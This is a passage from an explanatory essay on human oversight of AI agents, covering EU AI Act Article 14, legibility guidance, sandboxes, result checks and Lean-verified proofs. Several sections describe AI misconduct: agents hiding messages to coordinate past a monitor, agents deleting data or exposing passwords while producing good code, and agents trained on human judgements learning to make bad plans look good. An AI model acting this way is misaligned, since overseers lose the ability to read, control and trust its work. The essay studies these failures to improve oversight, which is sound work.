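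A sentencing scheme in Virginia shows how little an approval step can reveal when nobody has to give reasons. Judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison for some low-risk offenders. They could follow or ignore it without explanation, because either choice complied with the guidelines. The state counted how often judges complied, but only a later statistical study found that Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than White defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso acknowledges the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap.

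### What the law and guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

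These duties do not apply yet. Under an EU amending law of July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

Many agents may fall outside the article. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's oversight duties a poor fit for systems that companies build to work largely without people.

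Article 14 sets no minimum for how many harmful outputs an overseer should catch. Even if a company installs a stop button and trains its staff about automation bias, its overseers might still miss most harmful plans. Testing the overseers with planted examples, as Anthropic did, would give a regulator much better evidence that the oversight works.

Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 is more specific about agents. One of its ten principles is legibility, meaning that an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning are presented in terms that users and operators can understand. Under this principle, developers should build interfaces that explain these things, and organisations that use agents should decide which important actions to flag as they happen. This is closer to explaining a plan than to changing it, so the agent doesn't have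 to choose a worse plan to make it easier to follow, but the approach still depends on the explanation being true.

The guidance treats human oversight as a separate principle and acknowledges that people can't approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends reserving human decisions for points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. Asking less often seems sensible, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention.

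### When agents talk to one another

An overseer who can follow each agent's plan may still miss what several agents have arranged among themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists possible failures that include communication drifting beyond what people can read and hidden messages that let agents coordinate without a monitor noticing.

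If developers reward a group of language-model agents only for results, the reward does not keep the agents' messages to one another in plain English. An overseer could then see ordinary actions without knowing what the agents had agreed to do next. Diplomacy agents that practise only with copies of themselves run a similar risk.

### Checking results and limiting actions

Sometimes an overseer who can't follow a plan can check what it achieved instead. Nobody had to understand AlphaGo's move 37 to see who won the game, and the hospital supervisor can confirm that a parcel reached the right ward without knowing why the robot took the loop. Programmers do the same when they run tests on an agent's code.

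A check on the result covers only what it measures. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent can delete data or expose a password while producing good code. Someone who inspects only the code would miss this. A check also comes too late if the harm is hard to undo, so it works best when the agent first carries out its plan on a copy of the system.

An organisation can also limit what an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's tools away from anything they could damage. The sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure it for each new ability the agent needs.

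Limits work even when the overseer is fooled. Suppose a sandbox prevents half of the harmful plans from doing damage, however normal they look. In the example of 1,000 plans, the number that do damage would fall from 18 to 9 when harmful plans conform, but only from 4 to 2 when they stand out. The sandbox prevents more damage when human review catches fewer harmful plans. But it will also block some sound plans, such as those that need internet access.

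When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were about limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers who see only a few such changes may well do better than testers who have already clicked through 50 requests.

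### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest check of this kind. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need for people to check the same work repeatedly. A proof verified this way can be certain even if it is too long or strange for anyone to follow.

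On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean catches slips that a tired reader may miss, such as a wrong sign in one step. People had to assess the remaining manuscripts, roughly 400, in the usual way. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers errors in research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

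As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but a person still has to read that statement to judge whether it matches the original problem. If the translation into code is wrong, Lean can accept a correct proof of a different statement.

Checking the statement is much less work than following the whole proof, and for a famous conjecture many experts know exactly what the statement should be. The check is harder when an agent proves that a program or a robot obeys a set of rules. Someone then has to judge whether the rules prohibit everything harmful, because the computer would correctly confirm that the robot obeys them even if they allowed it to do harm. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study found a very similar task difficult.

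### Tasks without a checker

How much an overseer has to follow therefore depends on the task.

| Task | What can check the result | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Lean, if someone has written the proof as code | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software repair | Tests | Behaviour the tests don't cover, and side effects |
| Hospital delivery | Confirmation that the parcel arrived | Damage or risk along the way |
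| Legal advice | A qualified lawyer | Most of the advice |
| Long-term strategy | Nothing until the results arrive, perhaps years later | The whole plan |

Reid and colleagues name law and long-range planning as areas where agents struggle because there is no quick way to verify their work. A lawyer has to read legal advice to assess it. For a long-term plan, nobody can look up the best answer, and early mistakes affect everything that follows. Choosing whom to hire or how to reorganise a hospital raises similar problems.

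For these tasks, an overseer has little choice but to follow the plan, so requiring explicable plans could help most here, but it could also do the most harm. Without an automatic way to score the work, developers are likely to train agents on people's judgements of it, which can teach an agent to make bad plans look good. Before relying on such an overseer, an organisation could mix harmful plans written to look ordinary with real ones and count how many of the harmful plans the overseer stops.
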